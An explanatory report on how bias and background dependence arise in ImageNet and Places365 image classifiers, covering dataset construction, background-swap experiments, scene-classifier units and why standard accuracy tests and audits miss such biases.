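# How biases in ImageNet and Places365 classifiers are found, and why they go unnoticed

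## What do ImageNet and Places365 classifiers do, and what counts as a bias in one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are trained on labelled photographs. An algorithm adjusts millions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. ImageNet and Places365 are two large collections of labelled photographs. ImageNet's labels mostly name objects ("hummingbird", "fireboat"), and Places365's name kinds of scene ("bedroom", "junkyard").

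This procedure does not mark which part of a photograph the label refers to. Many of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures, for example, also show a bird feeder. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched a network's internal features for objects that often appear alongside the labelled one, then collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. Four different classifiers still classified these photographs as hummingbirds.

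### The two datasets

The full ImageNet database follows WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and in August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. But according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to a much smaller set, the 2012 version of the dataset used in a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this set as having 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. Another 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images are for measuring accuracy.

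The organisers gathered pictures by entering the class names into several image search engines. They also added broader words to the queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated them into languages such as Chinese and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged whether each picture contained the object, and the organisers included it once enough workers agreed that it did. To increase variety, the organisers encouraged workers to accept cluttered pictures. A photo of a hummingbird at a feeder could therefore be accepted, and its only label, "hummingbird", didn't mention the feeder.

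Estimates of label accuracy differ between studies. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found five errors, a precision of 99.7%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. They also found that 33.3% of the images show objects from several classes and 3.8% show none at all. The later figures are more trustworthy because the annotators were trained, studied similar classes side by side and could compare their answers with AI models' predictions. For example, they changed one label from "Saharan horned viper" to sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, and few crowd workers would have noticed the error. Volkov and colleagues add that when an image shows several objects, its single label typically names the one in the search query.

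In *Places*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) built the scene collection in a similar way. They searched for each scene name combined with 696 common adjectives ("messy", "sunny", "desolate"), found about 60 million images, and had Mechanical Turk workers accept or reject them. They then added a step that ImageNet's organisers do not describe. They trained a classifier on the accepted images, ran it on the remaining ones, and, for scenes with too few examples, sent workers the images it scored above 0.8. Some photographs are therefore in the collection because an earlier classifier gave them high scores, which may have favoured the cues that classifier relied on. Places365 is the subset covering the 365 scenes with more than 4,000 images each. It has 1,803,460 training images, plus 50 validation and 900 test images per class.

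Most people who use these classifiers never train one from scratch. Zhou and colleagues put their networks online for download, and Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, teaches students to load a ready-trained network in one line of code. Users then usually keep most of the network and retrain the last part for a new task. Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, found that 1,833 of 4,656 natural-science papers using deep learning had reused an existing network, most often by adapting it. Their count covers networks of every kind, not only image classifiers, but it shows that reuse is common. People who reuse a network trained on ImageNet may also inherit biases it learned from those photographs.

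### From photograph to probability

A photograph enters the classifier as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Layer after layer transforms this grid until a much shorter list remains, the feature vector, which summarises the image. In ResNet-18, a small and popular network, the list has 512 numbers; in its larger relative ResNet-50 it has 2,048. Write $\phi_j(x)$ for the $j$-th of these numbers when the image is $x$. The last layer holds one weight $w_{kj}$ for every pair of class $k$ and feature $j$, and a constant $c_k$ for each class. From these it computes a raw score, the logit:

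$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + c_k$$

A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_m e^{f_m(x)}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that answer matches the label.

Suppose a toy network has three classes and three features, which respond to beak and wings, to red plastic and to foliage. The weights are 2, 1.5 and 0.5 for "hummingbird", 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for "bee", and 0, 0 and 0.5 for "barn", and all constants are zero. A photograph of a feeder in a garden, without a bird, produces the feature vector (0, 2, 1). The logits are 3.5 for "hummingbird", 1.5 for "bee" and 0.5 for "barn", which the softmax converts to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. Without the feeder, the feature vector is (0, 0, 1), so all three logits are 0.5 and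 each class gets a probability of one third.

The logit adds evidence from red plastic to evidence from a beak without treating the bird's own features differently, so enough red plastic can make up for the complete absence of a beak. Real networks are harder to interpret than this example because their features are unlabeled and a single feature may respond to several unrelated things.

Because the softmax makes the probabilities add up to one, the classifier cannot answer "none of these", and it divides the probability among its classes even when a picture fits none of them well. For a photograph labelled "aquarium", one of Zhou and colleagues' scene networks gave 0.213 to "restaurant", 0.139 to "ice cream parlor" and 0.138 to "coffee shop". They class this as an error but point out that such answers are often not wrong as descriptions, because one place can fit several labels. This overlap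 is one reason their best network reached only about 55% top-1 accuracy in 2016, whereas the strongest model that Volkov and colleagues tested on ImageNet reaches 91%.

### The counterfactual test

Context means everything in an image other than what the label names, including the background and any other objects. What counts as context depends on the list of classes. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet has a class for the tench but none for "angler" or "person", so the angler counts as context, although a human viewer might well call the angler the subject of the picture. Context is even harder to separate from the label in scenes, because a label such as "bedroom" names the whole view, and the bed is part of what makes it a bedroom.

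A definition of bias that works for both datasets therefore has to do without a division into foreground and background. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, supply one. They start from a criterion in the study of fairness: a classifier that predicts gender should give the same answer for two images of the same person, one young and one old, if the images differ in nothing but age. They then let any attribute take the place of age. Let $I(b=b_1)$ and $I(b=b_2)$ be two images that differ only in attribute $b$, and let $P(\hat t \mid I)$ be the classifier's prediction for class $t$. The classifier passes the test if

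$$P(\hat t \mid I(b=b_1)) = P(\hat t \mid I(b=b_2))$$

and $b$ is a bias if the two sides differ. In the toy network the presence of a feeder moves "hummingbird" from 33% to 84% while the bird stays absent, so the feeder is a bias for that class.

Li and Xu searched pretrained ImageNet and Places365 classifiers for biases in this sense. They found attributes that few people would have thought to check, such as the shade of a cat's fur, whether a tower is the Eiffel Tower, the layout of a conference room and the number of beds in a bedroom.

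Read literally, the test is very strict, because almost any change to an image will shift a probability in the third decimal place. In practice, somebody has to decide how large a difference matters. Li and Xu consider a drop as small as 1.00 to 0.90 worth knowing about, even though the classifier's answer stays the same. A bias in their sense is therefore a dependence, and the classifier's answer can still be correct. The condition "differ only in" is also hard to meet. A second bed takes up floor space and changes the layout of the room, and photographs don't come with a matching picture in which everything else is the same.

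"Bias" in this sense covers much more than unfairness between social groups, though the two can overlap. Li and Xu mention hair length and the presence of children, which no law protects but which correlate with gender in photographs, so a classifier that relies on them may still treat men and women differently. Other biases do harm without involving social groups. Bell and Wang describe a network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise a metal token technicians place at the edge of the picture. Both the token's position and the rate of disease varied from hospital to hospital.

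### Spurious and harmful spurious features

The feeder belongs to a narrower family, which Neuhaus and colleagues define in terms of sets. Let $C_k$ be all images that contain an object of class $k$, here hummingbirds, and $S$ all images that contain some feature, here a feeder. The feature is correlated with the class if the two often appear together but some images contain the feature without the object. It is a spurious feature if the classifier uses it as evidence for the class. It is a *harmful* spurious feature if it alone is enough to trigger the prediction when the object is absent.

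A small number of training images can produce a bias. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%. Given the size of ImageNet's classes, 15% is between 110 and 195 photographs. They also report that such feeders appear in no other class of the training set. A feeder in an ImageNet training image therefore implies a hummingbird, and a network that learns this is right about its training data. The inference fails only outside the dataset, where feeders have no birds at them for most of the day.

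Labeling an empty feeder "hummingbird" may partly reflect the limits of the test. The 1,000 classes do not include "bird feeder" (the full ImageNet database does), the softmax forces an answer, and "hummingbird" is arguably the best available guess. These limits matter much less for another set of photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues show, in which bees sit on the feeder. The classifiers still chose "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the 1,000 classes. Similarly, jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains but more often with fireboats, so the classifiers label many fountains as fireboats.

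Other researchers use the word "spurious" more loosely. In statistics it describes a correlation without a causal link, but only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang examined relied on that meaning. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to hold on new data (126 papers), because the feature is irrelevant to the task (104), because relying on it does social or ethical harm (80), or because a human would not use it (53). The feeder is not part of a bird and misleads in gardens without birds, but relying on it does no social or ethical harm. Neuhaus and colleagues use "harmful" as a technical term for what the feature can do to a prediction, not for injury to people.

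### Context is not always a fault

It is harder to say whether a human would use the feeder, because people rely on context all the time. In *Learning Scene Gist with Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Object Recognition* (2018), participants named 51.4% of objects correctly when they saw little more than the object, and 68.5% when they saw the whole photograph. Context helps most when the object itself provides little information. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), the full image made people 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest.

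Context can also mislead people. For *When Pigs Fly* (2021), researchers showed people objects in places where gravity or habit would never put them, and accuracy on small objects was much lower than with no context. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, asked participants to reproduce a detail of an object they had just glimpsed, such as how far open a laptop was. Participants were slightly less precise when the scene did not suit the object than when the scene was neutral, and a suitable scene did not make them more precise than a neutral one.

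It is sensible for a classifier to be more confident that a blurry bird is a hummingbird when the bird is hovering at a feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues make this point when they distinguish spurious features from harmful ones. A person looking at an empty feeder may expect a hummingbird but will not report having seen one. Researchers can measure how heavily classifiers rely on context. Volkov and colleagues, for instance, found that the accuracy of some ImageNet models fell by more than 30 percentage points on tight crops around single objects.

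### Generators and attribution maps

The counterfactual test requires pairs of images that hardly exist as photographs. A generator, which is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, $z$, into an image, $G(z)$, can make approximate ones. The space of all such lists is its latent space. Nearby points give similar images, so a short step from $z$ to $z + \alpha w$, where $w$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is the length of the step, changes the image slightly. Along some directions the change is easy to describe, such as a face growing older or a bedroom gaining a bed. Images made at successive steps along one direction are called traversal images. By running the classifier on each of them, a researcher can see how its output probability changes with the attribute. However, a direction may change several attributes at once, in which case the pair no longer differs only in $b$.

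An attribution map is a heat map, laid over an existing photograph, of the regions that supposedly influenced the score for a prediction. Grad-CAM, the method that Neuhaus and colleagues use, takes one of the network's late layers, which still keeps a rough layout of the image, and estimates how much each part of that layout raised the score. This works well for the feeder, because the bright patch falls on the feeder and a viewer can see that it is not a bird. It helps far less with the shade of a cat's fur, because the map would light up the cat whether the classifier was responding to the shade of the fur or to the shape of the animal.

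## Why do these classifiers depend on background and context, and how strongly?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower a single number, the loss, and that number does not depend on where in the photograph the evidence lies. For a photograph $x$ with label $y$, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\log p_y(x)$$

Cross-entropy loss is close to zero when the classifier gives the labelled class a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. A network that recognises a hummingbird by its beak has the same loss as one that recognises it by the feeder, if both give "hummingbird" the same probability. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) points out that cross-entropy does not explicitly encourage a network to keep its answer when the background changes.

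### How surroundings become evidence

The training algorithm repeatedly takes some photographs and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers their loss. In the last layer, a single photograph changes the weight between feature $j$ and class $k$ by

$$\Delta w_{kj} = \eta\,\big(y_k - p_k(x)\big)\,\phi_j(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. The formula multiplies an error by the strength of a feature. Any feature that is active while the classifier underrates the correct class therefore gains weight for that class, whether it comes from the object or from something beside it.

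Before training, the toy network with three classes has all its weights at zero and gives every class a probability of one third. A photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder produces feature values of 2 for beak and wings, 2 for red plastic, and 1 for foliage. Training on it raises the "hummingbird" weights for beak and wings and for red plastic by $\eta \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2$ each, or about $1.33\eta$, and the weight for foliage by half as much. Photographs of bees and barns also contain foliage, so training on them lowers its "hummingbird" weight. No photograph of another class contains a feeder, so the weight for red plastic stays high.

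ImageNet photographs tend to show each kind of object at a typical position and size and in typical surroundings, according to *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025).

A network can keep relying on the feeder even after it has learned what a hummingbird looks like. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) examines tasks in which the object alone determines the label, so the best possible predictor for the training data ignores the surroundings. Networks trained in the usual way still relied on them. According to the paper, this happens because training enlarges the margin, the lead of the correct class over the others. The loss never quite reaches zero, and raising the probability of an already recognised bird from 90% to 99% still lowers it from 0.105 to 0.010. Extra evidence from a feeder helps raise that probability.

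Surroundings can also slow down learning about the object. *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives by how much for a task with two classes, in which an easily learned background feature agrees with the label in a share $\lambda$ of the photographs. Suppose the network has so far learned only the background. It then gives the class that the background suggests a probability of $\lambda$. Its remaining error is $1-\lambda$ on the photographs where the background is right and $\lambda$ on the others, so the average error is

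$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

This error drives all further learning. The error would be one half if the background were uninformative ($\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$), so the network learns about the object at $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times the speed it would with an uninformative background. If the background agrees with the label in 95% of photographs ($\lambda = 0.95$), the network learns about the object at 19% of that speed.

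*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a stronger result for a case where the true signal is harder to learn than the spurious one. The label depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on, so the network must combine them to find the true signal, while the spurious signal is a simple sum. The spurious feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it, and the spurious feature always ends up dominant when the correlation is at its maximum. These proofs explain why the dependence arises, but they concern small networks and artificial data, so measuring its size in ImageNet classifiers requires experiments.

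### ImageNet-9

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut ImageNet photographs apart and recombined the pieces. They first merged 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine coarse ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They kept only photographs in which annotators had drawn exactly one rectangle around an object, which left 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. The resulting dataset is ImageNet-9, and its unaltered photographs form the set called ORIGINAL.

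Xiao and colleagues made backgrounds without objects by removing the whole rectangle around the object, then either leaving it black or tiling the picture with the largest strip of background outside it. They did not fill the hole with a neural network, because it might have learned that a gap on a flower usually contains an insect. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that traces an object's outline, and pasted them onto the tiled backgrounds of other photographs. In MIXED-SAME the new background comes from the same class, in MIXED-RAND from a randomly chosen class, and in MIXED-NEXT from the next class on the list, so that it always suggests the same wrong answer for a given class. They checked the test images by hand and threw out bad cut-outs.

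Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone classified 40 to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, against 11% for random guessing. A little of this accuracy may come from the object, because the size of the missing rectangle is a clue to what was in it. Even a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only pictures. The 40 to 50% also measures how much information backgrounds contain, which is more than an ordinary classifier uses. Networks trained on the full ImageNet scored only 12 to 21% on the tiled backgrounds.

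The mixed sets measure how much the background affects a classifier when the object is still there. The table gives percentages for four copies of ResNet-50 trained on different sets of images. "All nine-class photographs" means every ImageNet photograph of the nine classes, including those without rectangles. This set is about four times as large as ORIGINAL.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on all nine-class photographs | Trained on ORIGINAL | Trained on MIXED-RAND |
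|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | 96.2 | 96.3 | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| MIXED-SAME | 82.3 | 89.9 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| MIXED-RAND | 76.3 | 75.6 | 53.6 | 71.5 |
| Tiled background only | 17.8 | 43.6 | 40.5 | 14.6 |

The ImageNet-trained network loses 19.9 points between ORIGINAL and MIXED-RAND, but the change of background class explains only part of that loss. Pasting also leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can confuse a classifier by themselves. MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND both have these flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them, 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points, isolates the effect of what the background suggests about the class. Xiao and colleagues call this difference the background gap. It ranged from 6 to 14 points across five ImageNet-trained networks, and from 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine coarse classes. Full ImageNet training uses finer classes and more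 photographs, but in their tests finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points and more photographs hardly reduced it, so the reason for the smaller gap remained open.

They also measured how many photographs a network could classify only with the help of the background. The network trained on ORIGINAL classified about 35% of test photographs correctly when they were intact but not in their MIXED-RAND version. This figure is probably too high, because it includes errors caused by the damage done by pasting. The network's accuracy fell by 12 points when the new background came from the right class, and by another 20 when the background was random. Perhaps a third of the photographs counted as needing their background were therefore misclassified because of the pasting.

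Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the foregrounds, they found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background made a ResNet-50 predict "insect" for up to 52% of the non-insect objects. These are worst cases, and backgrounds rarely caused errors in unaltered photographs. Only about 3% of those photographs were misclassified by the ORIGINAL-trained network but classified correctly when the object was placed on a random background.

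ImageNet-9 treats everything around the object as a single background, so it cannot show which feature, such as a branch, feeder or hand, affects the prediction. Spurious ImageNet, a later test set by Neuhaus and colleagues, tests such features one at a time.

### Training on shuffled backgrounds

If networks learn the background because it predicts the label, removing that correlation should remove their dependence on the background. The results in the last column of the table confirm this. The backgrounds in the MIXED-RAND training images carry no information about the class, and the network trained on them is equally accurate on MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND. On backgrounds alone it scores 15%, barely better than guessing. But its accuracy on intact photographs is 73.2%, almost 13 points lower than that of the network trained on ORIGINAL.

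Nauen and colleagues show that this drawback is avoidable. Their method, ForAug, cuts the labelled object out of each ImageNet photograph and uses an image-editing network to fill the hole with plausible background. During training, it pastes objects onto these backgrounds at varying sizes and positions and mixes in a growing share of intact photographs. With a basic training recipe, ForAug raised the accuracy of ViT-B from 69.5% to 75.5%. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. The background gap also shrank, mostly because accuracy on unusual backgrounds improved. Smaller networks did not gain ImageNet accuracy when the recipe already included the strongest standard distortions of the training images.

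Accuracy depends heavily on how the training images are made. When Nauen and colleagues pasted objects onto whole photographs, which still contained other objects, a small vision transformer reached 43.0% accuracy. Removing the original object from each background raised this to 68.7%, and adding intact photographs to the training set raised it to 81.2%. Xiao and colleagues' network had seen no intact photographs in training, which is probably one reason it did poorly on them.

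*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) refines this approach and tests it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land. When the training images showed every bird on its usual background, the paper's method beat the next best one by 44.3% on the hardest group of birds to classify.

### Measurements since 2020

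Better ImageNet classifiers extract more information from the background but depend on it less, a pattern already visible in 2020. Sehwag and colleagues tested 32 networks on 31,801 validation images, once with a white patch covering the object and once with the background replaced by white or a texture. With the object covered, a ResNet-18 named the right class out of 1,000 for 0.89% of images, and a far larger network trained on additional photographs did so for 5.88%. Some of these images still showed traces of the object, such as ants that the annotators had missed, but all the networks were tested on the same images. The stronger networks also lost less accuracy when the background changed. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet-9.

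By 2025 the gap had narrowed further. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) lists background gaps of roughly 4.6 to 6 points for several large networks with no special protection against misleading backgrounds. One of them, DINOv2, learned from unlabelled photographs before its developers adapted it to classification. Its larger version recognises 90.2% of the MIXED-RAND images, compared with 76.3% for the ResNet-50 of 2020.

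Other current networks do less well. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three encoders (networks that turn a picture into a feature vector) trained on captioned pictures. A simple classifier trained on each encoder's features, using the ORIGINAL photographs, had a background gap of 11 to 12 points. This is fairly compared with the gap of 13 to 22 points for Xiao and colleagues' networks trained on the nine classes, because in both cases the final layer learned from photographs in which background and class go together. Learning from captions evidently does not keep background information out of the features.

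How much a background matters also depends on the object. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut eight kinds of animals and vehicles out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. Li used half of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest way to assign one background to each object, then tested the other half on that assignment with new photographs. For the 14 held-out classifiers whose accuracy barely changed from pasting alone, mean accuracy was 50.3% with random assignments and 43.7% with the hardest one. The assignment that misled one set of classifiers therefore also misled another, as one would expect if the dependence comes from shared training photographs rather than accidents in a particular network. Accuracy fell more for weaker classifiers and less for those trained on more than ImageNet.

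Accuracy fell most for airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Compared with a plain grey background, a building lowered the first group's accuracy on airplanes by 51 points, while clouds lowered it by only 4. No background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. The scoring may partly explain this, because Li added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes belonging to an object, and many of those classes are dog breeds. In the collection Li used, 37% of photographs with an airplane also show a building, while only 2% of those with a truck show the sea, so the rarity of a combination does not fully explain the harm.

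### Using context without being misled by it

To keep a classifier from depending on the background, Aniraj and colleagues split it into two stages. The first stage looks at the whole photograph, because context helps it find the object, and selects the patches that belong to the object. The second stage receives only those patches and names the class. Earlier methods selected the object later, after the network's layers had already mixed background information into the object's features. With early selection, the background gap fell to 2.4 points.

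Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to discarding the background and to calling everything that frequently accompanies an object "spurious". Their method, RCOR, classifies both the object and the whole photograph and then chooses between the answers. A general-purpose detector proposes rectangles that may contain an object and gives each a score $w_k$ for how object-like its contents are. The classifier names the contents of each rectangle with confidence $p_k$, and RCOR keeps the rectangle $\hat k$ with the highest product $w_k p_k$. The classifier also names the whole photograph, with confidence $p_F$. The answer for the rectangle wins if

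$$w_{\hat k}\,p_{\hat k} > w_1\,p_F$$

where $w_1$ is the highest object score in the photograph. Otherwise the answer for the whole photograph stands.

In one of their examples, the classifier mistakes a tightly cropped car for a plug with 46% confidence but recognises the car in the full photograph with 80% confidence. In another, it identifies a cropped apple with 99% confidence but calls the full photograph a tennis ball with 89% confidence. RCOR classifies both correctly. The following accuracies, in percent, are for ConvNeXt, a modern network trained on ImageNet.

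| Test photographs | Whole photograph | Object only | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Hard ImageNet (classes closely tied to their surroundings) | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
| CounterAnimal (animals on rare backgrounds) | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual places and positions) | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them) | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 |

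Cropping alone improves accuracy on unusual backgrounds but lowers it on Hard ImageNet. RCOR keeps most of the improvement and avoids the loss. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, RCOR gains a point, though Janouskova and colleagues attribute part of this to combining two predictions, which tends to help anyway. Cropping also enlarges the object, which may explain much of the improvement on ObjectNet and CounterAnimal, where a plain central crop that didn't try to find the object reached 37.5% and 76.7%. The same crop reached only 13.8% on ImageNet-A, so finding the object did matter there.

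How useful context is depends on how reliable it is. Many fungi grow only in particular surroundings, and on a set of fungus photographs, accuracy was 47.6% with the whole picture. It fell to 45.0% when a network trained on crops was given only the fungus, and combining the two gave 48.2%. Context hurt accuracy on Spawrious, a set of artificial dog pictures in which each breed has one background in training and a different one in the test. Accuracy was 37.9% with the whole picture, 94.3% with only the dog and 83.0% with the two combined. RCOR cannot detect in advance that the background is misleading, so its result is sometimes a confident wrong prediction from the whole picture.

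### Evidence and shortcuts in scenes

All of these experiments first separate an object from its surroundings. Sehwag and colleagues consider that separation infeasible for scene datasets, so a test like ImageNet-9 cannot be applied in the same way to Places365. Researchers studying scene classifiers have instead examined which parts of an image these classifiers use.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network on 2.4 million photographs with 205 scene labels, from an earlier version of the Places collection. They then took pictures that the network classified correctly and removed objects one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the score least, until the network misclassified the picture. The bed remained to the end in 87% of bedroom pictures, while walls remained in 28% and windows in 21%. A bookcase remained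 in 96% of bookstore pictures, and paintings remained in 81% of art gallery pictures.

The network had also learned to detect objects, although its labels named only scenes. Each of its units responds to one learned pattern anywhere in the picture. Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly and asked what the images had in common. Of the 256 units in one late layer, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was, but at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for identifying a scene. One would expect this from a loss that rewards whatever predicts the label, but that does not fully explain the network, because 115 of the units detected no object.

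*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a Places365 classifier uses such units by switching some of them off. For "ski resort", the four most important of 512 units in one layer responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). Without the 20 most important units, it fell to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

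Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, dispute that these units should be called "object detectors". They argue that looking only at the images that activate a unit most strongly hides the many objects it misses and the many other things it responds to. They found low hit rates or frequent false alarms, including in units of Places365 networks that earlier researchers had described as detectors.

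The two sets of findings are compatible. Bau and colleagues report that one unit separates airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy when both groups count equally. Only 2 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are airplanes, so if the unit is right 85.6% of the time for each group, about 84 of every 85 images that activate it will show something other than an airplane. Such a unit is a poor detector by itself, but a scene classifier can use it as one clue among many. The ski resort result holds whatever the units are called, because switching them off lowered the accuracy.

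Snow, mountains, houses and trees are reasonable evidence for a ski resort, but a classifier that relied on them alone would also label an alpine village with no ski lift as a resort. A harmful spurious feature is easy to define for a hummingbird, because the bird is either in the picture or not, whereas a scene has no single object whose absence would show that the label is wrong. The counterfactual test can still show that a second bed changes the probability of "bedroom", as Li and Xu found, but a person has to decide whether it should.

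## Why does ordinary testing miss these biases?

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on photographs kept out of training. This test can miss biases because the test photographs resemble the training ones. Audits for bias miss others because auditors check only the attributes they suspect, and people cannot see some of the signals that networks use.

### Test photographs from the same source

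ImageNet's training and validation photographs were collected in the same way, so if feeders appear only with hummingbirds in one set, they probably do in the other. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "hummingbird" whenever it contains a feeder and otherwise names the animal correctly. The table gives invented numbers for two sets of 100 pictures, one from the same source as the training data and one from a garden camera.

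| Picture | Classifier's answer | Right? | Same-source test | Garden camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | hummingbird | yes | 15 | 10 |
| Hummingbird, no feeder | hummingbird | yes | 35 | 5 |
| Bee on a flower | bee | yes | 50 | 25 |
| Bee on a feeder | hummingbird | no | 0 | 10 |
| Feeder alone | hummingbird | no | 0 | 50 |
| **Accuracy** | | | **100%** | **40%** |

Accuracy is an average over groups of pictures:

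$$A = \sum_g \pi_g\, a_g$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the share of test pictures in group $g$, and $a_g$ is the classifier's accuracy on that group. The classifier is always wrong about feeders without hummingbirds, but a test set from the same source as the training data has no such pictures, so their weight is zero.

Taking test images from a slightly more varied source would not help much. If one bee picture in a hundred showed a feeder, the probability that a test with 50 bee pictures contained none of these would be $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. If the test did contain one and the classifier got it wrong, accuracy over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would fall by 0.002 percentage points.

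Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail and leaves faint traces in the pixels. They randomly assigned one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. Then they re-saved a chosen share of each class's training photographs with its assigned combination and the rest with random ones, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. As the share grew, accuracy on the original validation photographs eventually fell, but accuracy on validation photographs re-saved by the same rule rose. A developer who tested only on the re-saved photographs would have preferred the networks that relied most on compression traces.

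Developers also use held-out photographs to choose between versions of a network, which can favour versions that rely on a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tuned networks this way on several smaller datasets, including celebrity portraits, where a misleading feature usually accompanied the label. The chosen networks did consistently poorly on the minority of pictures where the feature did not help. Yet they often classified such pictures perfectly in the training set because they had memorised them, so checking their performance on those training pictures would not have exposed the problem either.

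New test photographs expose a shortcut only if it no longer predicts the right label in them. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) studied shortcuts in image frequencies. These are the wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture, that add up to a picture. For each ImageNet class, they searched for a set of about 5% of the frequencies that let a network keep recognising the class. Both convolutional networks and transformers relied on such sets for some classes. The shortcuts mostly corresponded to textures, so a network could use them to score well even on unfamiliar test sets that were meant to be difficult, as long as the pictures kept their texture. They hurt performance on drawings, paintings and other renditions.

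### Audits that begin with a guess

A developer who distrusts the overall score can test for a particular bias. Li and Xu describe the usual procedure, in which people guess which attribute might matter, collect and label pictures that vary in it, and compare the classifier's predictions. This works when the guess is right. For example, audits of face classifiers have found different error rates for different groups of people this way. But the procedure misses biases involving attributes that nobody suspects, because nobody labels pictures for them.

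The number of labelled pictures needed also limits how many guesses auditors can check. Testing one attribute with two values across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using 50 pictures per value in each class, would take 100,000 labelled pictures, twice the size of the validation set. Places365 would need its own collection. Li and Xu add that many methods for removing bias also need someone to name and label the attribute first, so these methods can't remove a bias that the audit misses.

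A reasonable check can miss a bias. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) reports that about 55% of ImageNet's "basketball" training photographs include at least one white person and 53% include at least one black person. An auditor who suspected a racial bias and counted the people in this class would have found the two groups almost equally represented.

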